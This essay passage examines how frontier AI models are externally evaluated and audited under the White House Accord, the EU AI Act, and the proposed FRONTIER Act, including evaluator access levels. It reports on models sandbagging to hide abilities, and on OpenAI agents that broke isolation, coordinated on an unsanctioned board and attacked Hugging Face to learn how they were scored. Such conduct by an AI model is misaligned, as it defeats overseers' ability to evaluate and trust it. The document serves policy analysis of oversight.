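On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the president calling this "self-policing". The board is the principal under the Accord, which could help if executives are hiding problems from their directors. This arrangement helps the public much less, because a board that wants to release a risky model can read the auditor's report and release it anyway.

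On December 3 the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for their board committees to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to notice if a company misses a date, but they will find it harder to judge the audits, because the Accord does not specify the auditor's access or require publication.

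Britain's AI Security Institute has public funding and its own technical staff, but no statute gives it a right to access models. It had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The institute might also lose access because of a decision in Washington. Conner leaves open whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

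### Europe's power to insist

The EU's Code of Practice also relies on evaluators that developers choose. Signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds no qualified evaluator. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers than the Code gives those evaluators. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever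 is higher.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These are the clearest protections against a false flag among the arrangements already in force, and they matter more here because the penalty is also the largest.

The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a developer's documents are insufficient or when officials want to investigate a wider risk, but it does not commit the Commission to examining any particular share of models. Like the regulator in the inspection game, officials with a limited budget have a reason to stop inspecting if developers seem to be behaving well. Routine examination therefore falls to the Code's evaluators, who depend on the developers.

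### From a flag to an order under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would link an outside examination to a government order. The bill has sponsors from both parties and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress had not passed it when Crowell & Moring wrote about it in October.

The bill would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. For "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, it would also require a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and whether the company followed them. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier's judgment would depend heavily on opinion, which is easier to soften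 than a transcript.

Verifiers would have a right of access to records, staff and systems, and their reports would have to describe any important limits on that access. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier finding. Each report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy. The department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

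The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill has no rule against replacing a strict one, although the department could write one into its regulations. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill has no similar ground for revoking the licence of a verifier that raises too many alarms. A verifier would therefore have one reason to please its client and another to flag anything doubtful. These pressures need not cancel out, because the client chooses a verifier for every contract, while the licence is at risk only if somebody discovers a failure.

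Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Perhaps few firms would accept the work without this protection, but it leaves the loss of their licence as the main penalty for careless verifiers.

The bill would give the developer 14 days after a critical report to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was enough. A developer that did not respond would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would not directly penalise a developer that responded but declined to make the changes, but it would leave the department to decide when corrective action is compulsory.

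If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the model's development, release or internal use suspended, with penalties of up to $10 million per day for violating the order. But the secretary would not have to act, so the second commitment problem, over whether a regulator will act on a doubtful result, would remain. Congress would learn of an order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about a referral that the secretary ignored. State attorneys general could sign up to receive referrals, so an ignored warning might still become known.

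The procedure for handling mistakes resembles the short hold and second test discussed earlier. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not renew it on the same facts. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and a decision would be due within 30 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A developer with a safe model could thus lose about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

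The bill would also bar states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. It would probably displace the Illinois audit, so a weak federal system could result in less outside examination than the states would have required.

### What different levels of access allow an evaluator to conclude

The Code of Practice provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". The word can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each meaning.

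At the first level, AL1, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. They learn little about how the developer built or tested it. A dangerous answer shows that the model can produce one, but if none appears, evaluators cannot be sure whether the model lacks the ability, refused to use it or needed a better prompt. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit minor updates and low-risk models.

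AL2 adds grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which make measurements more precise. Evaluators also receive substantial information about the model, which may cover its training, its safeguards and the developer's own test results. This helps them look for dangers that the developer's tests missed. A pass at this level is better evidence of safety, and AL2 might suit a model significantly more capable than its predecessor.

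AL3 gives evaluators comprehensive information and white-box access, which means they have full access to the model's internal workings and can retrain it. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the performance of every model that was hiding an ability. Evaluators at AL1 or AL2 cannot train the model this way, so AL3 is the most suitable level when a release decision depends on the result.

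Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both kinds of error, because evaluators with more time and context can also rerun a test that produced a false alarm. They do not estimate detection rates for the three levels.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit can provide about a company. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company, so they can begin to judge whether its practices match its claims. At AAL-3, they must take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

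Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. Very deep access to one model may not raise the assurance level much, because an evaluator that has studied every internal part of that model may know nothing about another model that the company uses only in-house.

An Illinois audit will be as broad as AAL-2 because it covers the company's internal controls, but an auditor that sees only documents will have to trust much of what the company says. A FRONTIER Act verifier would come closer to AAL-2 because it would have the right to interview staff and inspect systems. Neither could rule out deliberate deception, so both laws also need penalties for lying.

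### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

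Nobody could have learned this by testing a released model, because it required evidence about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned inside OpenAI's systems. A customer testing one agent at a time would also have missed how the agents worked together.

OpenAI set the terms of the visit. METR and Redwood Research could not query the model during their six days on site. Although they could reconstruct what had happened, they could not put the model in a similar situation to see how often it would attack again. They also could not test their explanation of the motive by telling new copies of the model how the evaluation worked and checking whether those copies still attempted the break-in. The two organizations had unusually detailed information about one incident but lacked even black-box access to the model that caused it.

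The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could order an assessment after such an incident, and the verifier would have the right to inspect systems without an invitation. Illinois law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It might therefore not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

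### The case for and against compulsory evaluation

The main argument for compulsory evaluation is that a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and is most likely to do so when a rival is about to launch.

A legal duty would apply to rivals at the same time, so no company would have to risk going first. Companies could try to agree on common standards themselves, as the Accord's signatories plan to do at regular meetings. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

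The most serious objection to compulsory access is security, since a thief might reach the model through the evaluator's account. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with several clients could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. A law that forced developers to give copies of their weights to many small organisations would be reckless.

Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the model, however, because they can run many white-box tests through the developer's servers, using accounts that expire. Illinois law lets developers restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons, but a ban on notes could make it very hard to check hundreds of transcripts. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's restrictions on a verifier to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored".

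Cost is a better argument for limiting the duty than for rejecting it. In the running example, an accurate examination costs 9 and saves society 1,950 if the model is dangerous. It is therefore worth requiring if the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. For most models the chance is probably well below that, but for the most capable ones it may not be.

The audit requirements depend on company size, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audit. The FRONTIER Act's audit would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that had raised billions to build a very capable model but had not yet sold anything would be exempt from both.

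Neither law would make a routine release wait for an evaluator's approval, so delay is a smaller problem than critics of compulsory evaluation sometimes suggest. But an auditor who checks annually may discover in March that a developer skipped a test the previous June, after millions of people have used the model. The prospect of an audit could still deter developers from skipping tests, but an audit this late can't protect the people who have already used the model.

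Some of the industry's resistance concerns the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier, broader draft of the federal legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that licensed specialists can keep up with the technology better than detailed rules in a statute. Compulsion might also lead developers to share less with evaluators, because a company that may have volunteered more than the law would require may let its lawyers decide what is "reasonably necessary" once it has a legal duty.

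The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve by careful drafting. If a duty begins before there are enough good evaluators, developers will use weak ones, whose reports will look official. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract specialised work and delays the duty until a year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client. But that year would begin for every very large developer even if the verifier had room for only one of them.
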